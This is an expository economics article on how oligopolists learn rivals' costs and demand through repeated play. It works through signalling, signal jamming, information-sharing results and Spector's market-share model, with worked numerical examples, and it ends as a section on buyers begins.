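# Learning about rivals' costs and demand in repeated oligopoly: when it raises profits and when it lowers them

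## The setting: firms that repeatedly observe one another without knowing everything

An oligopoly is a market with so few sellers that each one's choices affect the others' profits. Real firms mostly don't know their rivals' costs and the strength of demand, though textbook models usually assume they do. A cement maker sees the market price, and perhaps a rival's shipments, and has to infer from these whether the rival's kilns are cheap or expensive to run. The inference is useful if the two will meet again next month. A firm that knows its rivals are drawing conclusions from its output also has a reason to change that output to influence what they conclude.

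Economists have worked on this problem since the early 1980s, at first to explain how established firms keep entrants out, and later to study markets in which every firm has private information. Competition authorities must decide whether rivals may exchange data such as market shares, and economists mostly judge this by whether the data would help a cartel. Spector (2021), in *Market share transparency, signaling and welfare*, points out that the same data also change the conduct of firms that are not colluding, because the data reveal costs and firms take this into account when they act.

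### The repeated game

Before play begins, each firm learns something about itself that its rivals do not know, called its type. The type is usually the firm's marginal cost (the cost of producing one more unit), but it can also be the demand for the firm's product or the firm's patience. Rivals have only a prior belief, which assigns a probability to each possible type. Firms can also be uncertain about something that affects them all, such as the overall state of demand. Bernhardt and Taub (2014), in *Learning about Common and Private Values in Oligopoly*, study two firms facing both kinds of uncertainty at once.

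Most models assume that costs are independent across firms. *Stability Beyond Minty* (2026), a study of price competition with private costs, makes this assumption for mathematical convenience and does not claim that real costs are independent. When costs move together, a firm can infer something about its rivals' costs from its own before anyone has sold anything.

In each period, firms choose simultaneously, the market clears, and each firm sees some information about the outcome before choosing again. How quickly firms learn about their rivals depends on what they see. In the main model of Sweeting, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Output Signaling in Oligopoly*, firms see all past outputs, so a single period can be enough to reveal a rival's cost. In Bonatti, Cisternas and Toikka (2017), *Dynamic Oligopoly with Incomplete Information*, firms see only the market price, which also depends on random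 shifts in demand. A low price might mean that rivals produced a lot or that demand was weak, so learning takes time. Spector assumes demand is so noisy that a firm can learn nothing about its rival's output from the price. He then adds market-share data, from which each firm can compute that output exactly, and compares the two cases.

Firms' types may also change over time. Costs stay fixed in the models of Spector and of Bonatti and colleagues, so what a firm has learned stays true. In the main model of Sweeting and colleagues, costs drift from period to period, so old knowledge becomes outdated and firms always have something new to learn.

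A firm cares about the discounted sum of its profits,

$$\pi_1 + \delta\,\pi_2 + \delta^2\,\pi_3 + \dots$$

where $\pi_t$ is profit in period $t$ and the discount factor $\delta$, between 0 and 1, is the weight on next period's profit relative to this period's. Spector sets it to 1 in a game of two periods, and Sweeting and colleagues mostly use 0.99. A firm with a discount factor of zero would still learn from what it saw, but it would never give up a penny today to change what others believe tomorrow. *Risk-Averse Bayesian Games with an Unknown Type Distribution* (2026) builds its pricing example in just this way. Firms' realised costs become public at the end of every period and each firm looks only at its current loss, which leaves learning in the model and takes the strategic motives out.

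### How beliefs move

Bayes' rule says how to revise a probability after an observation. Suppose a firm thinks its rival is as likely to have low costs as high costs. A low-cost rival produces more, so a low market price occurs with probability 0.7 if the rival is low-cost and 0.4 if it is not. After a low price, the probability that the rival is low-cost is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.7}{0.5 \times 0.7 + 0.5 \times 0.4} = \frac{0.35}{0.55} \approx 0.64 .$$

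This revised probability is the posterior belief, and it serves as the prior for the next period. A second low price would raise it to about 0.75. A high price in the first period would have lowered it from 0.50 to 0.33. A low price comes 55% of the time, so the posteriors average to the prior (0.55 × 0.64 + 0.45 × 0.33 = 0.50), and a firm cannot expect its belief to rise or fall on average.

The firm being watched can expect that, because it knows its own cost. If a high-cost firm behaves as expected, it produces a low price with probability 0.4, and its rival's belief that it is low-cost averages about 0.45. If it secretly expands until a low price has probability 0.7, as it would from a low-cost firm, the rival still uses the old probabilities and its belief averages about 0.55. But those probabilities depend on how the rival expects each type to behave. If the rival expects high-cost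 firms to expand like this, a low price is equally likely from either type, and the belief stays at 0.50 whatever the price.

### Quantities, prices and the direction of the temptation

Whether a firm would like to seem efficient or inefficient depends on how rivals respond to it. Under quantity (Cournot) competition, firms choose how much to produce, and the price depends on their total output. Suppose two firms can each make a unit for 10, and the price is 100 minus total output. A firm that expects its rival to produce $q$ maximizes its profit by producing $(90 - q)/2$, so it makes 30 units if it expects 30 from its rival, but 29 if it expects 32. Choices are called strategic substitutes when more from one firm leads to less from the other, as it does here.

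In price (Bertrand) competition, firms set prices and customers decide how much to buy from each. Suppose each firm sells 100 units, minus twice its own price, plus its rival's price. If each unit costs 10 to make, a firm's best price is 30 plus a quarter of the price it expects its rival to charge. When it expects the rival to charge 4 more, it charges 1 more, so the two firms' prices are strategic complements.

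A firm that sets quantities gains when rivals think its costs are low, because they expect it to produce a lot and so produce less themselves. A firm that sets prices gains when rivals think its costs are high, because they expect it to charge a lot and so raise their own prices. Sweeting and colleagues describe both incentives and note that there can be exceptions, for instance when the products are complements.

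### What counts as an equilibrium

A perfect Bayesian equilibrium specifies both the firms' strategies and their beliefs. Each firm's strategy must be optimal given its beliefs, and the beliefs must follow from the strategies by Bayes' rule wherever the rule applies. For example, if the equilibrium strategies are for low-cost firms to produce 35 and high-cost firms to produce 30, a rival that sees 35 must conclude that it faces a low-cost firm.

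Bayes' rule does not determine what rivals should believe after an output of 33, which neither type was supposed to choose. The modeller has to specify that belief, and the choice matters because a harsh enough interpretation of any departure can sustain almost any behaviour. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, survey the ways theorists have tried to rule out far-fetched beliefs. Oligopoly models often use the intuitive criterion. Roughly, if an unexpected action would have hurt one type however observers interpreted it, they should not attribute the action to that type.

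A Markov equilibrium adds the restriction that past play matters only through current beliefs and, where relevant, the date. Once costs are revealed, for example, firms compete as they would in a single period, and none punishes a rival for a price cut two years ago. This assumption is strong, but it is useful here because it excludes the threats that sustain cartels. Without it, one could not tell whether profits had changed because firms learned something or because they had started to collude.

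Equilibria also differ in how much they reveal, and Kreps and Sobel give the standard definitions. In a separating equilibrium, different types act differently and observers can tell them apart, as with the outputs of 35 and 30. In a pooling equilibrium, all types act alike and observers learn nothing. Sweeting and colleagues describe a merged firm whose costs did not fall but which keeps producing as though they had, so that its rival will not expand. The firm earns less each period than it would at its best short-run output, and in their example this is worthwhile only if the discount factor is at least 0.53.

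Semi-separating play lies between separating and pooling. Suppose low-cost firms always produce 35, while high-cost firms produce 35 half the time and 30 otherwise. An output of 30 then shows that a firm has high costs, while an output of 35 only raises the probability that rivals assign to low costs from one half to two thirds.

Separation is possible because imitation costs some types more than others. Bonatti and colleagues explain that a low-cost firm can produce extra output more cheaply and also gains more when its rivals cut back. It can therefore raise its output to a level that a high-cost firm would choose not to match.

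### Signalling, signal jamming and screening

An informed firm signals when it distorts its action to change what rivals believe about its type. Spector shows that when the gap between high and low costs is wide, the outputs that maximise one-period profit are already so far apart that no high-cost firm would gain from imitating a low-cost one. Rivals then learn each firm's costs from its output, but he does not count this as signalling because no firm has distorted its output.

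A firm can engage in signal jamming without having private information about itself. Fudenberg and Tirole (1986) introduced the idea in *A "Signal-Jamming" Theory of Predation*, using a model in which everyone knows the established firm's characteristics and the entrant is unsure how profitable it will be. The entrant judges its prospects by its current profit, so the established firm competes aggressively to distort that evidence.

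The quantity example above shows how the trap works. Suppose neither firm is sure of the demand intercept, the 100 in the price formula. Each is supposed to produce 30, and if the price is 40, both infer that the intercept is 100. If one firm secretly produces 33, the price drops to 37, and its rival infers an intercept of 97 and plans for a smaller market. A rival that expects 33 will correctly infer 100. But if the first firm then went back to 30, the price would be 40, and the rival would infer an intercept of 103 and expand. The first firm therefore keeps producing the extra 3 units, even though this deceives no one.

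Signalling and signal jamming often occur together, and authors do not always use the labels in the same way. Sweeting and colleagues describe the overproduction in the model of Bonatti and colleagues as signal jamming. Bonatti and colleagues compare only part of the extra output to signal jamming, the part that is common to all cost types. The part that varies with a firm's own cost is signalling, and it is what lets rivals learn.

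In screening, the uninformed side moves first, choosing something to which different types will respond differently. Stiglitz and Weiss (1990), in *Sorting Out the Differences Between Signaling and Screening Models*, use this order of moves to distinguish screening from signalling, where the informed side moves first. A firm that raises its price to find out whether its rival is patient enough to follow is screening that rival.

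### Learning helps, compared with what?

Whether firms earn more or less by learning about one another depends on what their profits are compared with. The no-learning benchmark is the profit of firms that see nothing informative and so keep their priors throughout. The complete-information benchmark is the profit of firms that know all costs and demand from the start and play the one-period equilibrium every time. Spector uses the no-learning benchmark, while Bonatti and colleagues, and for the most part Sweeting and colleagues, use the complete-information benchmark.

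In the same market, learning can raise profits compared with never learning but lower them compared with complete information from the start, or the reverse. Take two periods with no discounting, and average profits over all the costs firms might have. Suppose, for illustration, that a firm earns 100 per period without learning and 104 with complete information. A firm that learns earns 98 in the first period, while rivals are watching it, and 104 in the second, once costs are known. Its total of 202 is more than the 200 it would earn without learning but less than the 208 it would earn with complete information from the start. If it instead earns 103 while being watched and 96 with complete information, its total of 199 is less than the 200 without learning but more than the 192 with complete information from the start.

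It helps to split the total. Write $\pi^N$ for one-period profit with prior beliefs, $\pi^C$ for one-period profit with complete information, and $\pi_1$ for what firms actually earn in the first period, while beliefs are forming. Define

$$V = \pi^C - \pi^N, \qquad B = \pi_1 - \pi^N .$$

The information effect, $V$, is the change in single-period profits when every firm knows everything, and it can be negative. The behaviour effect, $B$, is the gain or loss from distorted choices. If the first period reveals all costs, learning changes profits by $B + \delta V$ relative to the no-learning benchmark and by $B - V$ relative to complete information. If a paper reports only one of these totals, readers cannot tell the sign of $B$ or $V$ from it.

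A hybrid comparison isolates the behaviour effect, $B$. Spector notes that George Mailath, in a 1989 study of price competition, compared signalling firms with firms whose costs become public after the first period. The information effect is the same in both cases, so it cancels out. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2016), in *Information Acquisition, Signaling and Learning in Duopoly*, rely on the same logic. For a given quality of information, second-period profits in their model do not depend on whether firms distorted their first-period prices, because rivals account for the distortion and still infer correctly.

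Some equilibria contain only one of the effects. Under complete pooling nobody learns, so $V$ does not affect profit and any change comes from behaviour. When types separate without distortion, as in Spector's case of a wide cost gap, $B$ is zero and only information changes profit.

Over many periods, the division by date no longer works, because firms learn and distort their output at the same time. Bonatti and colleagues instead write a firm's output at each moment as the sum of its best short-run response, given its current beliefs, and a forward-looking term that reflects how much its output moves the public belief and how much the firm gains from moving it. One can still define an information effect at each date as the change in profit if firms held their current beliefs but made only short-run choices, and assign the rest to behaviour. But the two effects are not fully separate, because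 signalling makes firms' outputs respond more sharply to their costs, which makes the price more informative and lets everyone learn faster than they would from undistorted play.

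## What it is worth to know a rival's cost or the state of demand in a single period

If firms compete only once, they have no future profits to protect and gain nothing by misleading a rival. The difference between their profits with complete information and with only prior beliefs is then the information effect, $V$. Its sign depends on whether firms set quantities or prices, and whether they are uncertain about costs or demand.

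### Quantity competition with private costs

Two firms sell the same product at a price of $A - q_1 - q_2$. Their marginal costs, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are independent, each with mean $c$ and variance $v$. We assume costs never differ so much that a firm would want to shut down.

Start with firms that know only their own costs. Firm $i$ maximises $(A - q_i - E[q_j] - c_i)\,q_i$, where $E[q_j]$ is the output it expects from its rival, and so produces

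$$q_i = \frac{A - E[q_j] - c_i}{2}.$$

The firms are alike before they learn their costs, so both have the same expected output. Averaging the equation gives $(A-c)/3$, and putting that back in gives

$$q_i = \frac{A-c}{3} - \frac{c_i - c}{2}.$$

At its best output, a firm's expected margin over cost equals the number of units it makes, so its expected profit is $q_i^2$. The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance, which gives

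$$\pi^N = \frac{(A-c)^2}{9} + \frac{v}{4}.$$

When both firms know both costs, each responds to its rival's actual output. Solving the two equations together,

$$q_i = \frac{A - 2c_i + c_j}{3}, \qquad \pi^C = \frac{(A-c)^2}{9} + \frac{4v}{9} + \frac{v}{9} = \frac{(A-c)^2}{9} + \frac{5v}{9}.$$

The information effect is therefore $V = 5v/9 - v/4 = 11v/36$, which is positive.

For example, suppose $A$ is 100 and each cost is 4 or 16 with equal probability, so the mean is 10 and the variance is 36.

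| Own cost | Rival's cost | Output, costs private | Profit, costs private | Output, costs known | Profit, costs known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 33 | 990 | 32 | 1,024 |
| 4 | 16 | 33 | 1,188 | 36 | 1,296 |
| 16 | 4 | 27 | 648 | 24 | 576 |
| 16 | 16 | 27 | 810 | 28 | 784 |
| Average | | 30 | 909 | 30 | 920 |

Markets where the two firms' costs differ account for 9 of the gain of 11. Total output there is 60 and the price is 40 whether or not the firms know each other's costs. When they do know, the lower-cost firm makes three more units and the higher-cost firm three fewer, and each unit shifted to the lower-cost firm saves 12. The other 2 come from markets where the costs are equal, because two low-cost firms gain more from producing less than two high-cost firms lose from producing more.

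A firm gains from knowing its rival's cost, but it gains more from the rival knowing its own. If only firm 1's cost becomes public, firm 1's expected profit rises by $7v/36$ and firm 2's by $4v/36$. Firm 1 gains because when its cost is low, firm 2 produces less, which raises the price when firm 1 has a lot to sell. Firm 2 produces more when firm 1's cost is high, but the lower price then hurts firm 1 less because it is selling less.

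Shapiro (1986), in *Exchange of Cost Information in Oligopoly*, found that sharing cost information raises expected profits with linear demand and any number of firms. He also modelled how firms decide whether to join a trade association that shares members' cost data, and found that the only stable arrangement is an association of the whole industry, which no group of firms could do better by leaving. Customers lose, however, because total output varies less when firms know each other's costs and one expands as the other contracts. Consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, less what they do pay) grows more than proportionally with output, so buyers gain more when output is above average than they lose when it is below average by the same amount. In the example, consumer surplus falls by 5 while the two firms together gain 22, so total surplus rises by 17.

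### Price competition with private costs

Now let firms set prices, with demand for firm $i$'s product equal to $a - p_i + b\,p_j$ and $b$ between 0 and 1. A firm that knows only its own cost charges

$$p_i = \frac{a + c_i + b\,E[p_j]}{2}.$$

The average price is $\bar p = (a+c)/(2-b)$, and each firm's price departs from it by half the departure of its own cost from the mean. Expected sales at the best price equal the margin $p_i - c_i$, so expected profit is the average of the squared margin:

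$$\pi^N = (\bar p - c)^2 + \frac{v}{4}.$$

With both costs known, the two pricing equations give

$$p_i - c_i = (\bar p - c) - \frac{2-b^2}{4-b^2}(c_i - c) + \frac{b}{4-b^2}(c_j - c).$$

Squaring, averaging and subtracting $\pi^N$ leaves

$$V = v\left[\frac{(2-b^2)^2 + b^2}{(4-b^2)^2} - \frac14\right] = \frac{v\,b^2(3b^2-4)}{4(4-b^2)^2}.$$

This is negative for every $b$ between 0 and 1. At $b = 1/2$ it is about $-0.014v$, and the loss never exceeds $v/32$, roughly a tenth of the gain under quantity competition.

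A firm that sets prices still gains from knowing its rival's cost, by about $0.018v$ at $b = 1/2$, but it loses $0.032v$ when the rival learns the firm's own cost. Suppose $a$ is 100, $b$ is one half and each cost is 5 or 35 with equal probability. With private costs, each firm expects its rival to charge 80. If one firm's cost becomes public and is 5, its rival expects it to charge a low price and so charges 78 on average. If the cost is 35, the rival charges 82 on average. The rival's price falls or rises by the same amount, but the firm loses customers when it earns about 67 on each and gains them when it earns about 53. Disclosure lowers the firm's expected profit by 67.25 when its cost is low and raises it by 52.75 when its cost is high, an average loss of 7.25.

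Hornig and Stadler, in *No Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, derive the same two effects for any number of firms selling substitutes. Each firm does best to hide its cost, whatever the others disclose. Jeitschko, Liu and Wang (2018) found a related loss in a two-period model of price competition. More accurate early estimates of cost make the firms' later prices move together more closely, which lowers their later profits.

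Under price competition with linear demand, public information about costs hurts buyers as well as firms. Spector notes that it lowers both consumer and total surplus.

### Uncertainty about demand

The literature's results look contradictory unless one separates several kinds of uncertainty about demand. A firm might know the strength of demand for its own product but not for its rival's. Both firms might face the same unknown demand and each have a private estimate of it, which they could pool. Or neither might know anything about that common demand until a source such as a public statistic reveals it to both.

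Stadler (2012), in *Simultaneous Signaling in Markets with Private Demand Information*, calculates profits when each firm has its own independent demand. Under quantity competition, strong private demand has the same effect as low private cost, since only the difference between the demand intercept and the cost matters to the firm. Sharing information again raises profit by 11/36 of the variance. Under price competition, sharing information about private demand also raises profits, although sharing information about costs lowers them. Sharing demand information helps because a firm with strong demand charges a high price, and if its rival knows this and raises its own price, the firm gains customers when its margin is large.

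Common demand needs a little more algebra. Let the intercept $A$ have variance $s$, and give each firm a signal equal to the true departure of $A$ from its mean plus independent noise. Write $r$ for the share of a signal's variance that comes from demand, so that $r = 1$ means a perfect signal and $r$ near 0 a useless one. A firm that sees a signal $y$ estimates the departure in demand at $ry$, and expects its rival to have seen $ry$ too. If each firm adds $k$ units for every unit of its signal, the best response under quantity competition requires $2k = r - rk$, so $k = r/(2+r)$. The part of expected profit that depends on information is then

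$$\frac{s\,r}{(2+r)^2} \ \text{ with private signals,} \qquad \frac{2\,s\,r}{9(1+r)} \ \text{ with pooled signals.}$$

Private data are worth more than pooled data whenever $r$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. With $r = 1/2$, private data are worth $0.080s$ and pooled data $0.074s$, so pooling lowers profits even though it gives both firms a better estimate of demand. Clarke (1983) likewise found that firms never gain from pooling, and are indifferent only if their data contain no noise or nothing but noise.

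But if neither firm knows anything about $A$ and both then learn it exactly, expected profit rises by $s/9$, or $0.111s$. Announcing the true level would help even firms that already hold signals with $r = 1/2$, raising their gain over having no information from $0.080s$ to $0.111s$. Firms' unwillingness to pool their estimates is therefore not evidence that learning about demand hurts them.

The table below gives the change in each firm's expected profit as a multiple of the relevant variance. The quantity column is for identical products, the price column is for $b = 1/2$, and the pooled signals have $r = 1/2$.

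| What firms learn | Quantity competition | Price competition |
|---|---|---|
| Each other's private costs | +0.306 | −0.014 |
| Each other's private demand | +0.306 | +0.052 |
| Each other's noisy signals of common demand | −0.006 | +0.133 |
| A common demand level that neither knew anything about | +0.111 | +0.444 |

Most of the literature asks a slightly different question, whether a firm would choose to disclose what it knows. Gal-Or (1985), in *Information Sharing in Oligopoly*, let firms decide how much to reveal about common demand before they set quantities, and found that in the only equilibrium no firm reveals anything. In the example with $r = 1/2$, disclosing its signal while its rival stays silent lowers the information part of a firm's profit from $0.080s$ to $0.056s$. Li (1985), in *Cournot oligopoly with information sharing*, obtained the same result for common demand, but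 found full disclosure when firms are unsure about something specific to each of them, such as its cost. Vives (1984), in *Duopoly Information Equilibrium*, showed that when firms compete on price, sharing information about common demand is a dominant strategy for each firm if the products are substitutes. This result reverses if the products are complements, like printers and ink.

Vives found that when firms set quantities and sell substitutes, keeping their demand signals private is never the best outcome for society. At $r = 1/2$, pooling the signals would raise consumer surplus by about $0.028s$ and lower the two firms' combined profit by only $0.012s$.

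### Raith's account of the signs

Raith's *A General Model of Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (1996) brought nearly all of these models into one framework. Currarini and Feri's survey, *Information sharing in oligopoly*, summarises his explanation as two effects of disclosure on the disclosing firm.

One effect of disclosure is that rivals learn about the discloser's profit function. In the framework the survey uses, this always helps the discloser. It is the only effect when each firm already knows its own costs and demand perfectly, or when what one firm knows has no bearing on another's profits. In those cases, a firm gains by disclosing private costs under quantity competition, and private demand under either quantity or price competition.

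The other effect of disclosure is that rivals learn about their own profit functions, which happens when demand is common and signals are noisy. A rival that learns demand is probably high produces more if it sets quantities and charges more if it sets prices. The discloser loses in the first case, because it wanted to expand too, and gains in the second. Both effects favour disclosure under strategic complements, but they conflict under strategic substitutes, where Raith showed that the harmful effect is larger if demand is common.

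Price competition with private costs doesn't fit the profit function in Currarini and Feri's survey, which has no term in which a firm's private information multiplies its rival's action. A price-setting firm's profit, $(p_i - c_i)(a - p_i + b\,p_j)$, contains such a term, $-b\,c_i\,p_j$. A higher price from the rival sends the firm more customers, but each is worth less to it when its cost is high, which reverses the sign. Raith considered this case and concluded that the result for two firms, that they conceal their costs, does not extend to larger markets. Hornig and Stadler traced his conclusion to an error and showed that firms conceal their costs however many of them there are.

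Pooling by agreement can raise profits even where disclosure by a single firm does not, because each firm receives the others' data in return. For common demand under quantity competition, Currarini and Feri report that pooling is profitable if an extra unit from a rival lowers a firm's price by less than $2/(n+1)$ times as much as an extra unit of its own, where $n$ is the number of firms. With two firms the threshold is two thirds, which identical products exceed because their ratio is one. Kirby (1988) showed that steeply rising marginal costs have much the same effect as differentiated products. In these markets all firms would gain from an agreement to pool, but each would prefer to receive the others' data and withhold its own.

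### Why firms can't simply tell each other their costs

Most of this literature assumes that firms commit to disclosure before they know their own costs, and that they can hide what they know but not lie about it. If firms can lie, the gain of $11v/36$ is hard to obtain. In the quantity example, if firms announce their costs and believe one another, a firm with a cost of 16 earns 680 on average by announcing it truthfully. If it announces a cost of 4, its rival produces four units fewer, and the firm earns 788. Every high-cost firm would lie, so nobody would believe an announcement of low cost.

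Goltsman and Pavlov (2014), in *Communication in Cournot oligopoly*, proved that this problem goes well beyond linear examples. They studied two firms that exchange free, unverifiable messages ("cheap talk") and then set quantities once. If every type of firm always wants to produce something, costs are independent, and a rival's output lowers a firm's price by a constant amount per unit, then no equilibrium conveys anything that changes expected outputs. This holds even with several rounds of messages, provided that the number of rounds is fixed in advance. The argument is easiest to follow when the firms are alike and each can send one of two messages. If the messages meant different things, one of them would lead the rival to produce more than the other would, whichever message the rival had sent. Every type of firm wants its rival to produce less, so no type would send that message.

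Goltsman and Pavlov give counterexamples showing that the conditions matter. If some firms have costs so high that they would not produce even as monopolists, those firms gain nothing by lying, so a firm's announcement that it can produce is credible. Talk can also be informative if demand is nonlinear in a way that makes some types of firm care more than others about how unpredictable their rival is.

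A neutral mediator can help even when direct talk between the firms does not. In Goltsman and Pavlov's main example, the price is 3 minus total output, and each firm has a marginal cost of 0 or 2. No firm can produce more than $x$ units, and a low-cost firm always wants to produce that many. Each firm privately reports its cost to the mediator, who makes an announcement only if both report high costs. A high-cost firm can still make its rival cut back by claiming to be low-cost, but it then hears nothing and must choose its output without knowing what its rival will do.

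When $x = 0.9$ and a firm has a 70% chance of having low costs, an honest high-cost firm earns about 0.035 on average. With open announcements, it could earn 0.069 by lying. With the mediator, it would earn only 0.032 by lying, so it tells the truth, and both firms produce the same quantities as they would if they knew each other's costs. The mediator can achieve this because only the high-cost firm needs to know what its rival will do. Low costs must also be likely enough, which at $x = 0.9$ means a probability of at least about 63%.

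Goltsman and Pavlov extend the scheme to a continuous range of costs, with a mediator who announces only whether the lowest reported cost is above some threshold. A threshold that induces honest reports exists if costs are spread widely enough and high-cost firms value information about their rivals relatively more than low-cost firms do. When firms report honestly, none is worse off than without communication, whatever its cost. With five or more firms, private messages among them can replace the mediator. Aggregation may be what makes firms willing to report honestly, which complicates the usual advice to competition authorities that aggregate data is safer than data on individual firms because cartels find it harder to use. In an example with linear demand and uniformly distributed costs, the scheme raises total surplus but lowers consumer surplus.

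Another way for firms to make a claim credible is to spend money visibly, for instance on advertising. In Stadler's model, firms want to claim that demand is strong. He finds that for one common family of demand distributions, the benefits of sharing exceed the spending only if products are sufficiently differentiated and very high demand is possible but rare enough to skew the distribution. Firms that meet repeatedly can also back a claim with their current output or price.

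### Why information can hurt in a game

More information never hurts a lone decision maker. A monopolist with no costs sells $q$ units at a price of $A - q$, where $A$ is equally likely to be 80 or 120. If it doesn't know $A$, it does best to produce 50 and earns 2,500 on average. If it learns $A$ first, it produces 40 or 60 and earns 2,600 on average. It could have ignored the information and still produced 50, so learning $A$ could not have made it worse off.

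This argument fails when a firm has rivals, because their behaviour changes too. Suppose two firms can each hold their price, offer a discount in the north, or offer one in the south. Only one region's customers will respond to a discount, and it is equally likely to be either region. If both firms hold, each earns 5. If only one firm discounts in the right region, it earns 8 and leaves its rival with nothing. If both discount there, each earns 1. A discount in the wrong region attracts nobody and costs the firm 4.

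If neither firm knows which region is right, a firm that discounts while its rival holds its price earns 8 in the right region and 1 in the wrong one. That averages 4.5, less than the 5 it would earn by holding. Holding is also better if the rival discounts, so both firms hold and earn 5. Once both know the region, discounting there is better whatever the rival does, since it earns 8 rather than 5 if the rival holds and 1 rather than 0 if the rival discounts. Both firms then discount and earn 1. Either firm could promise to ignore what it had learned, but keeping the promise would cost it 3 whenever its rival held its price.

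In this game each firm still gains from its own knowledge and loses only from its rival's. If only one firm learns the region, it earns 8 and the other earns nothing. But a firm's own information can harm it when it chooses its output before its rival does. Einy, Moreno and Shitovitz (2002) cite Gal-Or's result that the first firm may be worse off for having information if the second can infer it from the first firm's output.

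## Quantity competition: producing more to look like a low-cost firm

If two firms that set quantities learn each other's costs for free, each gains 11/36 of the variance of costs per period. Learning from each other's output also involves a loss, because a high-cost firm would like to pass for a low-cost one, so low-cost firms have to produce more to set themselves apart. Spector's two-period model is simple enough for an exact comparison of the gain and the loss.

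### What a high-cost firm gains by passing for a low-cost one

Each firm has a marginal cost of $c_L$ with probability $k$ and $c_H$ otherwise, and its cost is the same in both periods. The expected price is $A$ minus total output. The margin a high-cost firm would earn on the first unit sold is $m = A - c_H$, and the cost gap is $d = c_H - c_L$.

For example, let $A$ be 120 and costs be 10 or 20 with equal probability, so $m$ is 100 and $d$ is 10. If firms cannot observe each other's output, a low-cost firm produces 37.5 units in each period and a high-cost firm produces 32.5.

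Now suppose both firms learn each other's output from market-share data after the first period. A high-cost firm that makes 32.5 units reveals its high costs. In the second period its rival then produces 40 units if the rival's own costs are low and 33.3 if they are high. If the high-cost firm makes 37.5 units instead, its rival mistakes it for a low-cost firm and produces 36.7 or 30. Either way the rival makes 3.3 units fewer, and the high-cost firm's expected second-period profit rises from 1,005.6 to 1,113.9. Its first-period profit falls by only 25, because with linear demand a firm that produces $x$ units more or less than its best output loses $x^2$.

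In general, a high-cost firm that passes for a low-cost one gains

$$G = \frac{d}{9}\left(m + d\left(\tfrac14 - k\right)\right)$$

in the second period. In the example this is 108.3, far more than 25, so outputs of 37.5 and 32.5 cannot be an equilibrium. A low-cost firm has to raise its output until copying it would cost a high-cost firm the whole of $G$, which means producing $\sqrt G$ more than a high-cost firm does. A high-cost firm can't avoid recognition, so it simply maximises its current profit. Its best output is half of what remains when it subtracts its rival's expected output, $q_H + k\sqrt G$, from $m$. Solving for $q_H$ gives

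$$q_H = \frac{m - k\sqrt G}{3}, \qquad q_L = q_H + \sqrt G .$$

(The main text of Spector's working paper prints these two labels the wrong way round, but the appendix has them right.)

In the example, a low-cost firm now makes 42.0 units and a high-cost firm 31.6. The high-cost firm cuts back slightly because it expects its rival to produce more. Average output per firm rises from 35 to 36.8, but each firm still correctly infers the other's cost.

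If the cost gap $d$ is wide enough, the low-cost firm doesn't need to produce extra to distinguish itself. Undistorted outputs differ by $d/2$, so copying the low-cost output would cost a high-cost firm $d^2/4$ in profit. This loss is at least as large as the gain $G$ once $d/m$ reaches $1/(2+k)$. With $k = 1/2$ and $m = 100$, the threshold is $d = 40$.

Spector proves that no other equilibrium satisfies the intuitive criterion. Suppose both types produced the same amount. Each extra unit costs a high-cost firm $d$ more than it costs a low-cost firm, so a low-cost firm can find an output so large that a high-cost firm would lose by choosing it, even if rivals then believed its costs were low. Rivals should conclude that only a low-cost firm would produce that much, which gives low-cost firms a reason to produce more than the common output.

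### Why small cost differences do the most harm

The table applies these formulas to $m = 100$ and $k = 1/2$. The calculations are new, since Spector reports consumer and total surplus but not profits. The loss and the gain are per firm, averaged over the costs firms might have, and measured against the profits of firms that never learn.

| Cost gap $d$ | First-period loss | Second-period gain | Change over both periods |
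|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 122.2 | +122.2 |
| 30 | 35.8 | 68.8 | +33.0 |
| 25 | 51.7 | 47.7 | −4.0 |
| 10 | 76.9 | 7.6 | −69.3 |

Learning raises two-period profit when $d/m$ is above about 0.26 and lowers it below that. Compared with having complete information from the start, learning lowers profit at every cost gap, because firms lack the information in the first period and may also distort their output.

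The distortion fades very slowly as the firms become more alike. The first-period loss peaks at about 77 when $d$ is near 11, and at $d = 1$ it is still 35.4, while the gain from knowing costs has shrunk to 0.08. This happens because a high-cost firm's gain from imitating a low-cost one is roughly proportional to the cost gap, whereas its loss from imitating is the square of the output gap. At $d = 1$, undistorted outputs differ by only half a unit, so a high-cost firm would lose 0.25 by copying and earn 11.1. To deter it, a low-cost firm has to make 3.3 units more than a high-cost one. Halving a small cost gap reduces the distortion by only about 30%, but it reduces the value of knowing costs by three quarters.

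A firm loses very little profit when its own output differs slightly from its best level, but it loses much more when its rival expands, because that lowers the price of everything the firm sells. At $d = 10$, 69.6 of the loss of 76.9 comes from the rise in average output. The other 7.3 comes from spreading the two types' outputs further apart than their costs justify.

The break-even cost gap is easier to judge as a share of the profit margin. Two high-cost firms that know each other's costs each earn $m/3$ per unit, so learning raises profits only if the cost gap is more than about three quarters of that margin. Rivals that use similar technology and buy similar inputs are probably less uncertain about each other's costs than that. If so, the model implies that learning lowers their profits.

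These averages combine different results for the two types of firm. At $d = 30$, a low-cost firm gains 215 over the two periods and a high-cost firm loses 149. At $d = 10$, the high-cost firm loses 108, and the low-cost firm also loses 30 because it spends more on being recognised as low-cost than it gains from the recognition.

Learning is worse for profit when firms are more patient. If firms gave the second period half the weight of the first instead of equal weight, then at $d = 25$ the temptation would be too weak to require any distortion, and learning would raise profit by 23.9 instead of lowering it by 4.0. The share of low-cost firms matters less. The break-even value of $d/m$ is about 0.22 when one firm in ten has low costs and 0.31 when nine in ten do.

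The size of the loss also depends on accepting the intuitive criterion, which is hardest to accept when nearly all firms have low costs. When $d = 10$ and $k = 0.99$, low-cost firms in the model produce about 40 units instead of 36.7 to prove that their costs are low, although their rivals were already 99% sure of it. The average loss is 148 per firm, while knowing rivals' costs for certain is worth 0.3. Both types would earn more if they both made 36.6 units and rivals treated any other output as a sign of high costs. The intuitive criterion rules this out however rare high-cost firms are, but real firms might well settle on it anyway. They would then learn little about each other's costs and lose little profit.

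Verified disclosure would avoid the problem. If a trade association could audit the firms' costs and publish them before the first period, each firm at $d = 10$ would earn 15.3 more over the two periods, whereas learning from market shares lowers its profit by 69.3.

### What publishing market shares does for buyers

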